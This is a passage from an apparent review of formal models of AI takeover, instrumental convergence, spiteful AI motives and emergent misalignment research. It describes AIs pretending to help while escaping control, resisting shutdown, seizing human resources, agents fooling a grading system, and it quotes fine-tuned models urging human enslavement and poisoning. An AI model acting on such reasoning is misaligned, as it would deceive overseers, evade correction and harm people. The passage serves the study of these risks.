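The lineage must also be unable to restore itself too well, and h_A/h_H has to stay below

h_max = (2s − 1)p / [(1 − p)c] − (1 − s)

With p = 0.02 and c = 0.10, s_min is 85.5% for a lineage that cannot restore itself. With perfect targeting, h_max is 0.20, so alignment can disappear even when a lineage's ability to restore itself is only a fifth of humans' ability to restore it.

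These thresholds assume that instances act independently, so a lineage can mix the two kinds of behaviour. If all its instances always acted together, as Salib and Goldstein suppose many copies of an AI might, the lineage could not protect itself by mixing behaviours, and selection would favour either full alignment or none. In the same example, targeting accuracy would have to exceed 99.4% instead of 85.5%.

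To find out whether humans survive, Lo and Zhao add an equation for human growth per human generation:

I_H = γ_H + Λ(ν)[f_A·β₊ − (1 − f_A)β₋]

Here γ_H is the growth rate without AI, and ν is the number of AI instances per human. The function Λ(ν) measures how strongly AI affects human life. It is zero without AI and rises towards a limit, Λ_∞, as AIs multiply. The coefficient β₊ is the benefit of aligned activity, and β₋ is the harm from self-directed activity. Humans keep growing however numerous the AIs become if the aligned share is above

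f_req = (β₋ − γ_H/Λ_∞) / (β₊ + β₋)

Lo and Zhao prove that if the share stays below this level, the human population falls towards zero. The proof requires that the AI population can outgrow the human one without human help. A human generation spans 25 to 120 AI generations, so an AI population that can grow by itself at all will usually meet this condition.

Suppose γ_H = 0.10, β₊ = 0.75, β₋ = 0.25 and Λ_∞ = 1. The required share is then (0.25 − 0.10)/1 = 15%. The table uses these invented values with p = 0.02 and c = 0.10.

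| Targeting accuracy s | Self-restoration h_A/h_H | Aligned share | Human growth per generation when AIs vastly outnumber people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.02 | 18% | +3% |
| 0.95 | 0.02 | 12% | −3% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 9% | −6% |
| 0.85 | 0.02 | 0% | −14% |
| 1.00 | 0.25 | 0% | −14% |

When the aligned share is 9% or 12%, evolution preserves some helpful behaviour, and humanity still dies out. The conditions for survival are

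s > s_req = [(1 − p)(1 + h_A/h_H) + p/c − f_req] / [1 − p + 2(p/c − f_req)]

or, equivalently, for a given targeting accuracy,

h_A/h_H < h_req = (2s − 1)(p/c − f_req)/(1 − p) − (1 − s)

They apply when f_req is between 0 and p/c. In the example, the required targeting accuracy for a lineage with no self-restoration rises from 85.5% to 95.4%. With perfect targeting, the limit on h_A/h_H falls from 0.20 to 0.05.

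The decline begins only once there are enough AI instances per person. Suppose Λ(ν) = ν/(1 + ν), so that AI has half its maximum effect when there is one instance per person. With an aligned share of 9%, the human population grows until there are about 1.7 instances per person and then starts to shrink. This happens because the AIs have become numerous enough for the harm they were already doing to exceed normal human growth, without any instance changing its behaviour.

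### How the help can disappear

A lineage can spend resources on its own repair systems instead of on helping people. Each unit spent on helping people brings the lineage (2s − 1)h_H/c units of restoration after a shock, which is 9 units when s = 0.95, c = 0.10 and h_H = 1. Once a unit spent on self-repair yields more restoration than a unit spent on helping people, the best strategy switches abruptly from helping them to not helping them at all.

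This can happen without any new technology. If humans can restore only a fixed number of AI instances, each instance's chance of rescue falls as the AI population grows. The ratio h_A/h_H then rises until it passes h_max, and alignment disappears.

Humans may also stop checking which AIs deserve their help. Checking takes effort, and everyone benefits from better-behaved AI whether or not they check. In Lo and Zhao's model, the habit of checking is inherited, and people who check leave fewer descendants and eventually die out unless they receive enough of the benefit themselves. Treating the habit as inherited is the least convincing part of the model, because people and companies can change how they treat AI systems within months. But checking could still mostly disappear if companies leave it to one another.

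If fewer people can restore fewer instances, a decline in the human population lowers h_H, which makes alignment less valuable to the AIs and speeds up the decline. In the example with s = 0.95 and h_A/h_H = 0.05, if h_H is proportional to the human population, the aligned share falls from 9% to about 4% when the population halves, and to zero when about 37% of people remain.

The same feedback can help humans, because a growing population can restore more instances and so encourage more alignment. Lo and Zhao simulated 1,000 histories that differed only in when shocks occurred. In 52% of them, alignment reached the required level within ten human generations. Humans survived in one history after five shocks in the first human generation, but died out in another after only one. The shocks held back the AI population and gave humans time to grow.

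In this model, an AI population that cannot restore itself does not drive humans to extinction. As the human population shrinks, each shock destroys more of the AIs, and the AIs' effect on humans weakens. In one simulation, humans declined, the AI population collapsed, humans recovered and the AIs began to multiply again. Butler was right that dependence can protect people, but here it does so because the AIs collapse first, not because they are kind.

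Humans could also control AIs directly by preventing some of the self-directed instances from replicating. Suppose that helping people reduces an instance's offspring by 10%, pretending to help by 15%, and escaping human control by 20%, and that inspectors misjudge 10% of instances. Genuine help is then the best strategy only if the penalty removes between about 12% and 56% of an instance's offspring. A weaker penalty leaves self-directed instances with the advantage, while a stronger one favours pretence because honest instances are sometimes penalised by mistake and successful pretenders never are. Lo and Zhao's real examples of similar behaviour include the July 2026 intrusion into the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which had also tried to fool the system that graded them.

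Control may have no lasting effect. Suppose the penalties end, humans restore instances regardless of their conduct, and helping people lowers an instance's relative fitness by 5% per generation. After 50 AI generations, or about one human generation, the ratio of fully aligned to self-directed instances falls to about 8% of its earlier value.

### One coefficient for attack, competition and neglect

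A self-directed instance in this model needs no intentions toward humans. It puts all its resources into replication, and Lo and Zhao assume that this harms people without specifying how. They define alignment by an AI's behavior, regardless of its motives. A spiteful AI would count as aligned if it ran hospitals to secure its own restoration, and an AI that cared about people would still count as self-directed if it used all its resources to copy itself. The model is therefore compatible with any value of w.

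The harm coefficient β₋ could describe at least three situations. In the example it is 0.25, and each of these could produce that figure:

- **Attack:** the AIs kill people or destroy what they live on.
- **Competition:** the AIs buy up farmland and electricity, and people can afford fewer children.
- **Neglect:** people have come to rely on AIs to run the water supply, and the AIs stop maintaining it.

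The human population would follow the same path in all three cases, but the remedies would differ. People would need defences if they faced attack, a secure share of resources if they faced competition, and a water system they could run themselves if they faced neglect.

The same mathematical expression can describe a planned war or harm that may have no plan behind it. In the war model, attackers reduce the growth of the other population by a × u/v per head, which is their aggression multiplied by the number of attackers per victim. If every AI is self-directed and Λ(ν) = ν, which Lo and Zhao allow, the AIs reduce human growth by β₋ × N_A/N_H per head, which is the same expression with different symbols.

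Lotka–Volterra competition has a slightly different form, because the loss per person depends on the total number of AIs instead of the number of AIs per person. Good data might distinguish the two forms, but could not show whether AIs meant to harm anyone, since losses from careless pollution could follow the same curve as losses from an attack.

In Lo and Zhao's model, a self-directed instance would replicate in exactly the same way if there were no people, so the simplest reading is that it harms people as a side effect, as road builders harm ants.

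### Mutual benefit under governance

Chakraborty (2026), in *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence*, starts from mutualism, a relationship in which two species benefit each other. AIs supply people with predictions and labour, while people supply AIs with data, energy and maintenance. The model gives every person and AI a level of physical viability, psychological trust and social legitimacy, and gives each AI a level of development as well. If x is the list of all these levels, they change according to

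dx/dt = b − Ax − νx³

where b is support from outside and the cubic term prevents unlimited growth. (Here ν is a constant, not the number of AIs per person.) The matrix A combines self-limitation (Q), governance (G), penalties for conflict (K) and mutual benefit (M). A sufficient condition for the system to settle at a single stable point from any start is

λ_min(Q + γG + λK) > δ·λ_max(M)

The left-hand side is the weakest effect of the forces that restrain the system, the right-hand side is the strongest effect of mutual benefit, and the other symbols are weights. Mutual benefit can therefore make the system less stable.

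A version with one human variable and one AI variable shows why. Suppose each receives outside support of 1, loses its own level at a rate of 1, and gains k times the other's level. Without the cubic term, both settle at 1/(1 − k), which is 2 when k = 0.5 and 10 when k = 0.9. Above k = 1, each drives the other up without limit. If governance adds 0.2 to the rate of loss, the system stays stable up to k = 1.2, but both sides get less from the relationship, settling at 3.3 instead of 10 when k = 0.9.

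Chakraborty also simulated a simpler system with four variables: human viability, AI development, governance and conflict. The coexistence index is high when the first three are high and conflict is low. The domination index measures the AI's advantage over humans and governance.

| | Coexistence index | Domination index | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate governance | 0.991 | 0.000 | 0.060 |
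| No governance | 0.320 | 0.452 | 0.374 |
| Excessive governance | 0.352 | 0.000 | 0.207 |

In a further test, Chakraborty varied the starting levels of AI development and governance across 1,225 combinations. About 52.5% of the combinations ended in coexistence, 40.5% in domination by AI and 7% in a state that brought little benefit to either side, but these shares don't estimate how likely each outcome is. The starting level of AI development mattered most, and AI that started out highly developed usually came to dominate.

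The formal theorems reveal less about hostility than the simulations do. Chakraborty assumes that the whole system always moves to raise one shared score, which increases with safety and mutual benefit and decreases with conflict. No party can pursue its own advantage at the expense of that score, so the theorems exclude the kind of conflict that the other models are meant to explain. They also define a coexistence equilibrium as any point where the system comes to rest, even if people are badly off there.

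### Coefficients that nobody has measured

The main weakness of these models is that nobody has measured their coefficients for humans and AI. Chakraborty says that the simulations test the model's internal consistency and do not measure real societies, and that researchers would first have to define its abstract variables in measurable terms. Affili and colleagues similarly lacked reliable data on human wars, so they derived their equations from first principles.

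Lo and Zhao call their thresholds theoretical conditions, not forecasts. They have no past events to estimate p from, because a shock, as they define it, eliminates every instance that nobody restores. The harm coefficient is even more doubtful. They assume that it is positive and that AI affects human births and deaths strongly enough to matter, but they do not support either assumption by explaining how people would lose food, income or safety.

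To see how much the unknown values matter, they drew 400,000 random combinations of them from illustrative ranges. When humans offered only restoration and AIs could not restore themselves, the aligned share exceeded the required share in 2.4% of the draws. Adding a reward worth 20% of an instance's normal yield raised this to 36.4%. Without any reward, the figure rose from 2.4% to 99.7% when they assumed more frequent shocks, less burdensome alignment, more accurate targeting and a lower required share all at once.

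## An AI that is indifferent to humans and takes what they need

Lo and Zhao assume that self-directed AIs harm people, but they do not explain how. Benson-Tilsen and Soares provide a mechanism in an older model, from *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016). Their AI places no value on what happens where humans live, but it can use the energy and materials there. In the model, nobody threatens to switch the AI off, and none of its available actions is defined as an attack.

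### Taking from a region that doesn't matter

Benson-Tilsen and Soares divide the world into regions. At each step, the AI shares out its resources, which can be energy, matter or technologies, among the regions and chooses an action in each one. The resources it sends to a region determine what it can do there, and its actions may use up resources or produce new ones. The AI's utility is the sum of the values it places on the final states of all the regions.

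The AI is indifferent to a region if it places the same value on every state that region could be in. Indifference to the region where humans live corresponds to w = 0. The AI then acts in that region only to get what it values in other regions.

A "cheap lunch" is a course of action in a region that brings the AI new resources without using up any it already had, although it may have to lend the region some to get started. The main theorem has two conditions:

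- The cheap lunch borrows only resources that the AI's plan for the other regions leaves free.
- The new resources let the AI carry out a plan elsewhere that is better than anything it could do without them.

If both hold and the AI is indifferent to the region, every optimal strategy takes new resources from it.

The proof is short. If the AI takes nothing from the human region, it gets at most the best result it can achieve elsewhere without that region's resources. The cheap lunch lets it do better, and nothing that happens in the human region can offset this gain, because the AI values all of that region's states equally. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that the theorem will seem trivial to readers who already found the informal argument obvious.

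The theorem does not show that the AI takes everything in the region. An AI that put one solar panel in a desert would satisfy it, and so would an AI that got the resources by trading with people. The definition of a cheap lunch is also too strict to cover the example Benson-Tilsen and Soares give, which is solar panels that eventually produce as much energy as was used to make them. Every step of a cheap lunch has to leave the AI's resources intact, and building a panel uses some of them up.

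They conclude more broadly that an indifferent AI would leave people alone only if taking their resources used up more than it gained. They think this is unlikely on Earth, where each square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day and holds, on average, about 100 million joules in living matter. By these figures, burning every living thing on land would yield about as much energy as ten days of sunlight there. An AI that wanted energy would therefore have much more use for the land than for anything living on it.

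### A world made of bits

A toy example in the same paper shows an AI stripping a region of its resources. Each region is a row of bits. The AI can burn a bit, which destroys it permanently and yields one unit of energy, or use one unit of energy to flip a bit between 0 and 1. Its goal is to maximize a weighted count of 1s, where each region has its own weight. If the human region's weight is zero and there are enough 0s elsewhere, the AI burns every bit in the human region, or all but one.

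Suppose the human region is 1011 and the only other region is 0000. Without using the human region, the AI could burn two of the 0s in the other region and turn the remaining two into 1s. If it burns all four human bits instead, it can turn all four 0s into 1s. The table shows what happens if the AI also gives some weight to each 1 in the human region, when a 1 in the other region has a weight of 1.

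| Weight on a 1 in the human region | What the AI leaves there | 1s in the other region |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Nothing | 4 |
| Between 0.5 and 1 | Two 1s, with the other bits burned | 3 |
| Above 1 | 1111 | 1 |

People who want their region to stay as it is, at 1011, don't get that outcome in any row. An AI that cares little about the region uses it as fuel, and one that cares a lot rebuilds it to suit its own preferences. Benson-Tilsen and Soares expect the same of a powerful AI in the real world, because human preferences are complicated and the AI's values would be independent of them.

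### Would most goals lead to this?

The theorem covers any AI that could make use of extra resources. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, that includes AIs with almost any goal. In "Instrumental Convergence", part of the online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares compare these AIs to drivers, who have many different destinations but nearly all need to stop for fuel.

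*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proved the theorems that Saklakov relied on. A reward function gives each state of the world a number, and an optimal policy is a way of acting that earns as much reward as possible. Suppose an AI has to end up permanently switched off, in room A or in room B. These three states are worth 1, 2 and 3 in some order, so there are six possible reward functions. Being switched off is best under two of them, and a room is best under the other four. With 99 rooms, being switched off would be best under only one in a hundred reward functions.

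Turner and colleagues base their claim that "most reward functions" favour staying on on a count. They take a reward function, shuffle its numbers among the states in every possible way, and count how many of the resulting functions favour each action. By their definition, most reward functions favour one action over another if, whichever function they start with, at least as many of the shuffled functions favour the first as the second. The count does not estimate how likely developers are to build an AI with each reward function, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that some may be more likely than others.

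For an AI that discounts future rewards, the proof requires one option to contain a copy of everything the other offers. For an AI that cares only about its long-run average reward, it is enough to compare the lasting outcomes each option makes possible. In the video game Pac-Man, dying leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive keeps thousands of outcomes open. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even those unrelated to the game's usual score.

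Turner and colleagues define the "power" of a state as how well an AI could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, being switched off has a power of 1/2, because the AI is stuck in that state. A state from which the AI can choose freely between two lasting states has a power of 2/3, and one from which it can choose among nine has a power of 9/10.

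An AI can have power in this sense without having power over people. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that far-sighted optimal AIs would tend to gather resources at the expense of others, and they write that nobody yet understands formally when seeking power disempowers other agents. The theorems therefore give more support to the kind of self-defence in Saklakov's model than to an AI taking people's land.

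### From useful to likely

The theorems cover only optimal policies, in environments with a finite number of states that the AI can fully observe. Turner and colleagues point out that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal, but expect their main conclusions to generalise. Developers also try to choose good reward functions instead of picking them at random.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that proponents of the thesis conflate three claims: that power would help an AI achieve many goals, that AIs will probably pursue power, and that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. Turner and colleagues show at most that an AI would resist being switched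 off, and he argues that this does not establish that it would try to disempower anyone.

Thorstad also objects to drawing conclusions from how an agent would act if its rewards were shuffled. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. An AI's training also makes some values much more likely than others.

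Thorstad's other example replaces shutdown with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting different numbers of sheep, that the AI can never leave. If Dreamland has 100 states and two rooms lie outside it, the highest reward falls in Dreamland in 100 cases out of 102. Most reward functions would then favour counting sheep forever. Thorstad concludes that either developers could make AIs safe by offering them Dreamland, or a sensible AI would see that its states are all much alike. In the second case, it is hard to see why we could learn anything about shutdown by counting states either. He expects many of his objections to apply to later theorems too, including one by Krakovna and Kramar about trained agents.

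This is a serious problem for the counting argument, but not for Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorem, which describes one kind of AI and does not count reward functions. They still need a reason to think that developers might build an AI that is indifferent or nearly so. Thorstad is sceptical, partly because language models already understand a lot about morality. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused for moral reasons. This shows that the model could recognise the plan as wrong, but not what a system would do if it had the power to carry it out.

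In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow grants the assumption most favourable to the thesis, that a superintelligence's desires are a random sample from all possible desires. He gives each possible future an independent random value, so the AI is equally likely to prefer either of any two actions. He does find that the AI is more likely to choose actions whose results are predictable, to preserve its current desires, and to keep more choices open for later. But he finds no general bias towards survival or gathering resources.

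Keeping choices open can require an AI to risk its survival. Suppose the AI can either take a safe option that ends the game or play a round of Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. An AI with random desires is more likely to play, because more of the possible sequences of choices start with playing.

Gallow's result for pairs of actions is less reassuring when an AI has many plans to choose from. Suppose it has ten equally promising plans, nine of which begin by gathering resources. In any pair, each plan is equally likely to be the better one, but there is a 90% chance that the best of the ten begins by gathering resources. Gallow accepts this kind of reasoning, which produces the third bias he describes, but he doubts that getting rid of humans would open up more choices, since it would leave fewer agents to interact with. In an online reply to a commenter,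 he added that plans with more choices in them are also less predictable, and that he did not know which bias would be stronger in the commenter's example.

Gallow also starts from a different assumption than Benson-Tilsen and Soares. Their AI cares only about how the regions end up, and is indifferent to the region with humans in it. An AI with random desires has some preference about everything, including how it reaches its goal, so one that wants to calculate digits of π might dislike stopping to gather resources. It is also as likely to prefer a given future without people as a given future with them. Gallow's results don't contradict the theorem, because hardly any of the AIs he considers are indifferent to humans. He concludes that researchers need to find out what desires real systems are likely to have.

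Clark replies to Gallow that the argument about shutdown does not depend on the AI's desires being random, because it applies to any goal that takes time to achieve. Clark concedes that the argument establishes an incentive to avoid shutdown but does not predict that an AI would act on it, because it does not show how strong the incentive is compared with the AI's other reasons. The argument also concerns only survival, so it gives an AI no reason to take anything from people who pose no threat.

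Other philosophers question the steps between having a goal and pursuing the means to it. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that the thesis needs an account of what "promoting" a goal means. For instance, if it means making success more likely, an AI already certain to succeed would not promote its goal by taking more resources. Ward, Semler and a co-author argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals, which challenges even the item on the list that Gallow found most plausible. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, formalises the claim that power is useful for most goals and finds at least some truth in it, but thinks it may have limited use for prediction.

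### How much care is enough

An AI's motives therefore have to come from somewhere other than the theorems. But once they are given, it is easy to calculate whether the AI would take what people need. As before, the AI's gain has to exceed wL, where L is the loss to human welfare. If R is the value of the resources to the AI and c is the cost of taking them, it takes them if

R − c > wL

Let R be the value to the AI of the resources people need, c what the AI loses by taking them, and w the weight it gives to people's losses. An indifferent AI (w = 0) takes the resources whenever R is greater than c. If R = 100 and c = 20, it gains 80. If people would lose 1,000, an AI would refrain only if its w were above 80/1,000 = 0.08.

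The weight required is higher when people have less to lose. If the same resources were worth only 100 to them, w would have to be above 0.8. An AI with w = 0.1 would therefore refrain from the more harmful seizure but carry out the less harmful one. Over many years, such small losses could add up to a large one.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove a similar result for an AI that cares somewhat about the human region. Every optimal strategy still takes something from that region if the extra resources add more value elsewhere, by the AI's standards, than the difference in value between the region's best and worst states.

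Researchers disagree about whether an AI that cared slightly about humans would spare them. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has argued that it might, while Soares and Yudkowsky think that it probably would not. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne are closer to Christiano. They point out that a state seeking power does not necessarily obliterate all its competitors, since it may place at least a modest value on the welfare of people in other states. This comparison supports their view only weakly, because states also have to fear retaliation.

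The best argument for optimism is that leaving people alone could be very cheap. Earth receives only about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. If an AI could use all the rest, it would spare Earth as long as it was willing to give up a billionth of its total gains to keep humanity alive. (The real price would be higher if the AI also had to delay its work while it built an industry in space.)

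Abundant resources do not protect humans if w is exactly zero. Benson-Tilsen and Soares make this point against the physicist Frank Tipler, who argued that powerful agents would leave humans alone because resources are plentiful. An indifferent AI that already had the rest of the Sun's light would still take Earth's share if that share was worth more to it than the resources needed to collect it.

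The optimistic calculation also depends on what form the AI's care takes. It assumes that the AI wants humanity to survive and would give up as much as a fixed share of its resources for that. Suppose instead that the AI compares every possible use of each square metre of sunlight, and values use by people half as much as use by factories. It would then replace every field with a factory, however much sunlight there was elsewhere. This AI would leave people with nothing, even though it gives their welfare much more weight than the first AI does.

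An AI willing to spend resources on human survival might still not want what people want. If it valued having living humans around, it might keep a few thousand of them in housing that used as few resources as possible. People in the Bit Universe face this problem when the AI turns 1011 into 1111. An AI that cared slightly about people would protect them only if it cared about roughly the right thing, and w does not measure whether it does.

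### Keeping humans because they are useful

An indifferent AI might also spare people because it needs them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares discuss two writers, Mark Waser and J. Storrs Hall, who argued that cooperation and trade are useful for almost any goal, so that a powerful AI would behave ethically. If people supply the AI with something worth v that it would lose by taking their resources, the condition becomes

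R − c > v + wL

With R = 100 and c = 20, an indifferent AI leaves people alone if v is above 80. Benson-Tilsen and Soares agree that an AI would trade if that were the easiest way to get resources from the human region. They think this is reasonable to expect only while the AI is not much more powerful than humanity as a whole.

The value v can't exceed what it would cost the AI to replace the people. Farmers kept horses to pull ploughs until tractors became more economical, and then kept far fewer. If an AI could replace human technicians with robots at a cost of 30, the technicians would add at most 30 to the value of peace, however skilled they were.

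Usefulness also protects only as many people as the AI needs. If it needs a million technicians, it has a reason to feed them and perhaps their families, but not the other eight billion people.

### When the taking begins

In this model, the onset comes when the cost to the AI of taking the resources falls low enough. Suppose that R = 100, L = 1,000 and v = 0, and that taking the resources would cost the AI 360 today. The cost halves every year as the AI's technology improves, while the weight on human welfare stays the same.

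| Weight on human welfare (w) | The AI takes the resources when the cost is below | Onset |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | After 2 years |
| 0.05 | 50 | After 3 years |
| 0.08 | 20 | After 5 years |
| 0.1 or more | 0 | Never |

For the first two years, nobody could distinguish the indifferent AI from the one with w = 0.1 by watching how they treated people. The indifferent AI need not be hiding anything. It leaves people alone because the resources are not yet worth taking, and it takes them once they are. An AI with w = 0.08 behaves well for five years and then takes them too. In this example, weak care only delays the taking, and preventing it requires a weight of at least R/L.

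Greater abilities can also lower v, for example if the AI learns to build robots that replace human workers. R can rise if the AI finds a new use for land or energy. People can delay the onset by defending their resources well enough to keep c high, or hasten it by becoming so dependent on AI systems that c falls faster.

The kind of harm also depends on what c consists of. If c is mostly the cost of overcoming people's resistance, the AI has to plan against them, which makes its conduct instrumental hostility. If people are too weak to resist, c is just the cost of building the solar panels, and the AI would build them in the same places if nobody lived there. People would then suffer side-effect harm, like the ants under the motorway. An AI that grew steadily stronger could move from instrumental hostility to side-effect harm without any change in its goals.

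## An AI that wants humans to be worse off

An indifferent AI that became strong enough might give people as little thought as road builders give ants. A spiteful AI, with w below zero, would still take notice of people, because their losses are part of what it wants.

### What a negative weight changes

As the first comparison of motives showed, a spiteful AI will accept a loss to do harm. It also responds differently to trade and threats than an indifferent AI does. Suppose w = −0.5, so that a human loss of 2 is worth as much to the AI as a gain of 1 for its own goal. The table compares this AI with an indifferent one in two situations. In the second, the AI would gain 10 from an attack and humans would lose 20, but humans would retaliate, and the AI would then lose 15 and humans another 12.

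| Choice | Effect on the AI's own goal | Effect on human welfare | Change in utility at w = 0 | Change in utility at w = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|

| Trade with humans | +3 | +8 | +3 | −1 |
| Attack and suffer retaliation | −5 | −32 | −5 | +11 |

The indifferent AI trades and doesn't attack, while the spiteful AI attacks and refuses to trade. It refuses because it counts the human gain of 8 as a loss of 4. Humans could still persuade it to trade by accepting worse terms. If the AI gained 5 and humans gained 6, its utility would rise by 2. At w = −1, it would accept only trades in which it gained more than humans did.

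Threats are also much less effective against the spiteful AI. Retaliation deters the indifferent AI if it would lose more than 10, but the spiteful AI must stand to lose more than 26, partly because the fighting hurts humans too. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the same explanation of why spite makes war more likely: destruction seems less bad to a spiteful agent, and victory is worth more because the loser ends up with less.

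Spite can also make an AI attack sooner. In the earlier example where the cost of taking people's resources halved every year, the indifferent AI attacked after two years. An AI with w = −0.1 attacks after one year, because it counts the human loss of 1,000 as a gain of 100, and an AI with w = −0.3 attacks at once. If people had nothing the AI could use, the indifferent AI would never attack, but the one with w = −0.1 would still attack after two years.

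An AI that wants humans to be worse off would still be dangerous after it had defeated them. Let H = 0 stand for a world without people, and suppose the AI could use 10 units of resources to keep a population alive in such misery that H = −50. An indifferent AI would have no reason to do this. With w = −0.5, the AI's utility would be 25 − 10 = 15 higher than if humans were extinct, so it would prefer to keep them alive in misery.

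But spite does not always lead to war. In the bargaining model with even odds and war costs of 0.1 for the AI and 0.3 for humans, an indifferent AI accepts any share above 0.4, while an AI with w = −1 accepts only 0.6 or more. Humans who know which one they face can make an offer it will accept. If they don't know, they face the same gamble as with an AI that might be weak or strong. Offering 0.4 is better for them than offering 0.6 if they think the chance of spite is below 50%, even though a spiteful AI will then fight.

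### Where spite could come from

The Center distinguishes a general wish to frustrate others from vengefulness and from spite towards a particular group. Among people, spite towards outsiders is more common than the general wish and seems to have played a large role in past genocides. An AI could see humans as a whole as outsiders.

Competitive training is one possible origin of a spiteful motive. For example, an AI with 10 points in a game, facing a rival with 12, might be able either to gain 1 point or to give up 1 point to lower the rival's score by 5. The first move is better if developers select agents by their scores, but the second is better if they select whoever finishes ahead, because the AI then wins by 9 to 7. A reward equal to the AI's score minus its rival's would give w = −1 towards the rival. But an agent could also learn to harm rivals only because that helps it win, and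 it would behave the same way in the game. For the AI to want humans in general to be worse off, a spiteful motive learned this way would also have to extend from rivals in the game to people outside it.

Spite could also benefit an AI as a commitment. In the bargaining example, an AI that humans know to be spiteful gets at least 0.6, while an indifferent one might get only slightly more than 0.4. Training that rewarded the larger share could therefore favour spite, but only if the other side could recognise the spite and gave way.

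An AI could also learn to harm people as punishment. If it learns from human examples, it may copy people who retaliate even when they gain nothing by it. In another of the Center's examples, agents learn to cooperate because each would punish any betrayal forever. No agent betrays another during training, so none carries out the punishment, and training never corrects its severity. The agents might then punish someone outside training far more harshly than deterrence requires.

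A more direct route would be a sign error in the goal, where a developer who means to set w = 1 types w = −1. Pistono and Yampolskiy (2016), in *Unethical Research*, list mistakes in programming and in assigning goals among the accidental ways to create a malevolent AI. This mistake can only affect developers who have tried to make their AI care about human welfare, because changing the sign of a zero weight has no effect. A complete reversal would probably show up early in testing, since the AI would do badly on everything the developers measured, but a reversal in one rarely used part of the goal might not.

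People could also build a hostile AI on purpose. Pistono and Yampolskiy list armies, governments, criminals, doomsday cults and psychopaths seeking a place in history among those who might try. Most of them would want a weapon against particular enemies, and an AI could serve as one by following orders, without a negative w. A doomsday cult is the clearest case of a builder who would want w to be negative for everyone.

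### Emergent misalignment

In February 2025, Jan Betley of the nonprofit Truthful AI and his colleagues reported that language models could start to express hostility without being trained to. They called the effect emergent misalignment, because training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour made the models misbehave on unrelated subjects. *Nature* later published the work.

Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) describes how researchers collected 6,000 examples in which a user asks for a piece of code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw. The examples didn't label the code as insecure or mention hostility to people. The researchers then fine-tuned several existing models, which means they trained them a little further on this small dataset. One was GPT-4o, which at the time powered most versions of ChatGPT.

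Afterwards, when the researchers asked for three philosophical thoughts, a model wrote that AIs should enslave humans and rule the world. Asked for a wish, it wrote that it wished to kill humans who were dangerous to it, so that it would be safe. It suggested that a user who was tired of her husband bake him muffins laced with antifreeze.

These answers express different motives. Wanting to kill dangerous people to be safe is instrumental hostility, and an indifferent AI could want the same thing, but poisoning a stranger's husband would gain the AI nothing. The rate of "misaligned" answers covers both kinds, along with other malicious or harmful advice, so it does not measure how often a model expresses spite.

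The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on a selected set of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set. The original GPT-4o almost never did. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a smaller model, showed the effect at lower rates, and GPT-4o mini showed it only when asked for code. The researchers also found the effect in open models.

They also tested whether the models had merely lost their safety training by comparing them with models fine-tuned to stop refusing harmful requests. Those models gave malicious answers to innocent questions much less often than the models trained on insecure code. In another control, the training examples contained insecure code, but the user gave a harmless reason for wanting it, such as a class on computer security. Models trained on these examples answered ordinary questions normally, which suggests that the apparent intention behind the code mattered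 more than the code itself.

That control is less reassuring than it first seemed. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 models trained on the educational data still gave misaligned answers to some questions when the context resembled their training examples. A test without that kind of context could therefore miss the misalignment.

Training on bad advice has a stronger effect than training on bad code. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models on 5,400 examples of subtly harmful advice about medicine, law or security. They asked the models eight open-ended questions 30 times each and had another language model grade the answers. The last column gives the highest rate after training on good advice in the same three fields.

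| Model | Bad medical advice | Bad legal advice | Bad security advice | Good advice, highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23% | 24% | 27% | 0.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 21% | 21% | 27% | 0.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 28% | 17% | 19% | 0.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 35% | 25% | 27% | 0% |

A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, behaved similarly. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning it on risky financial data raised the rate from zero to about 41%. Results from different studies are not strictly comparable because their questions and grading differ. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also find that the effect varies by question within a model.

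### Persona features

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) examined GPT-4o's internal activity to find out why training on insecure code can make a model talk about enslaving people. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features. People can often tell what a feature represents by looking at the texts that activate it most.

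The researchers compared how active the model's features were before and after fine-tuning on bad advice, and picked the 1,000, out of 2.1 million, whose activity had risen most. They then "steered" the model by strengthening or weakening each one, and identified the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly.

The strongest of the ten features, which the team named "toxic persona", responds mainly to speech by morally questionable characters. When they strengthened it in the ordinary GPT-4o, the model answered in the style of a comically evil character. Weakening it in the misaligned models removed much of the misalignment. Several of the other nine features respond to sarcasm or satire, including long passages of deliberately bad advice.

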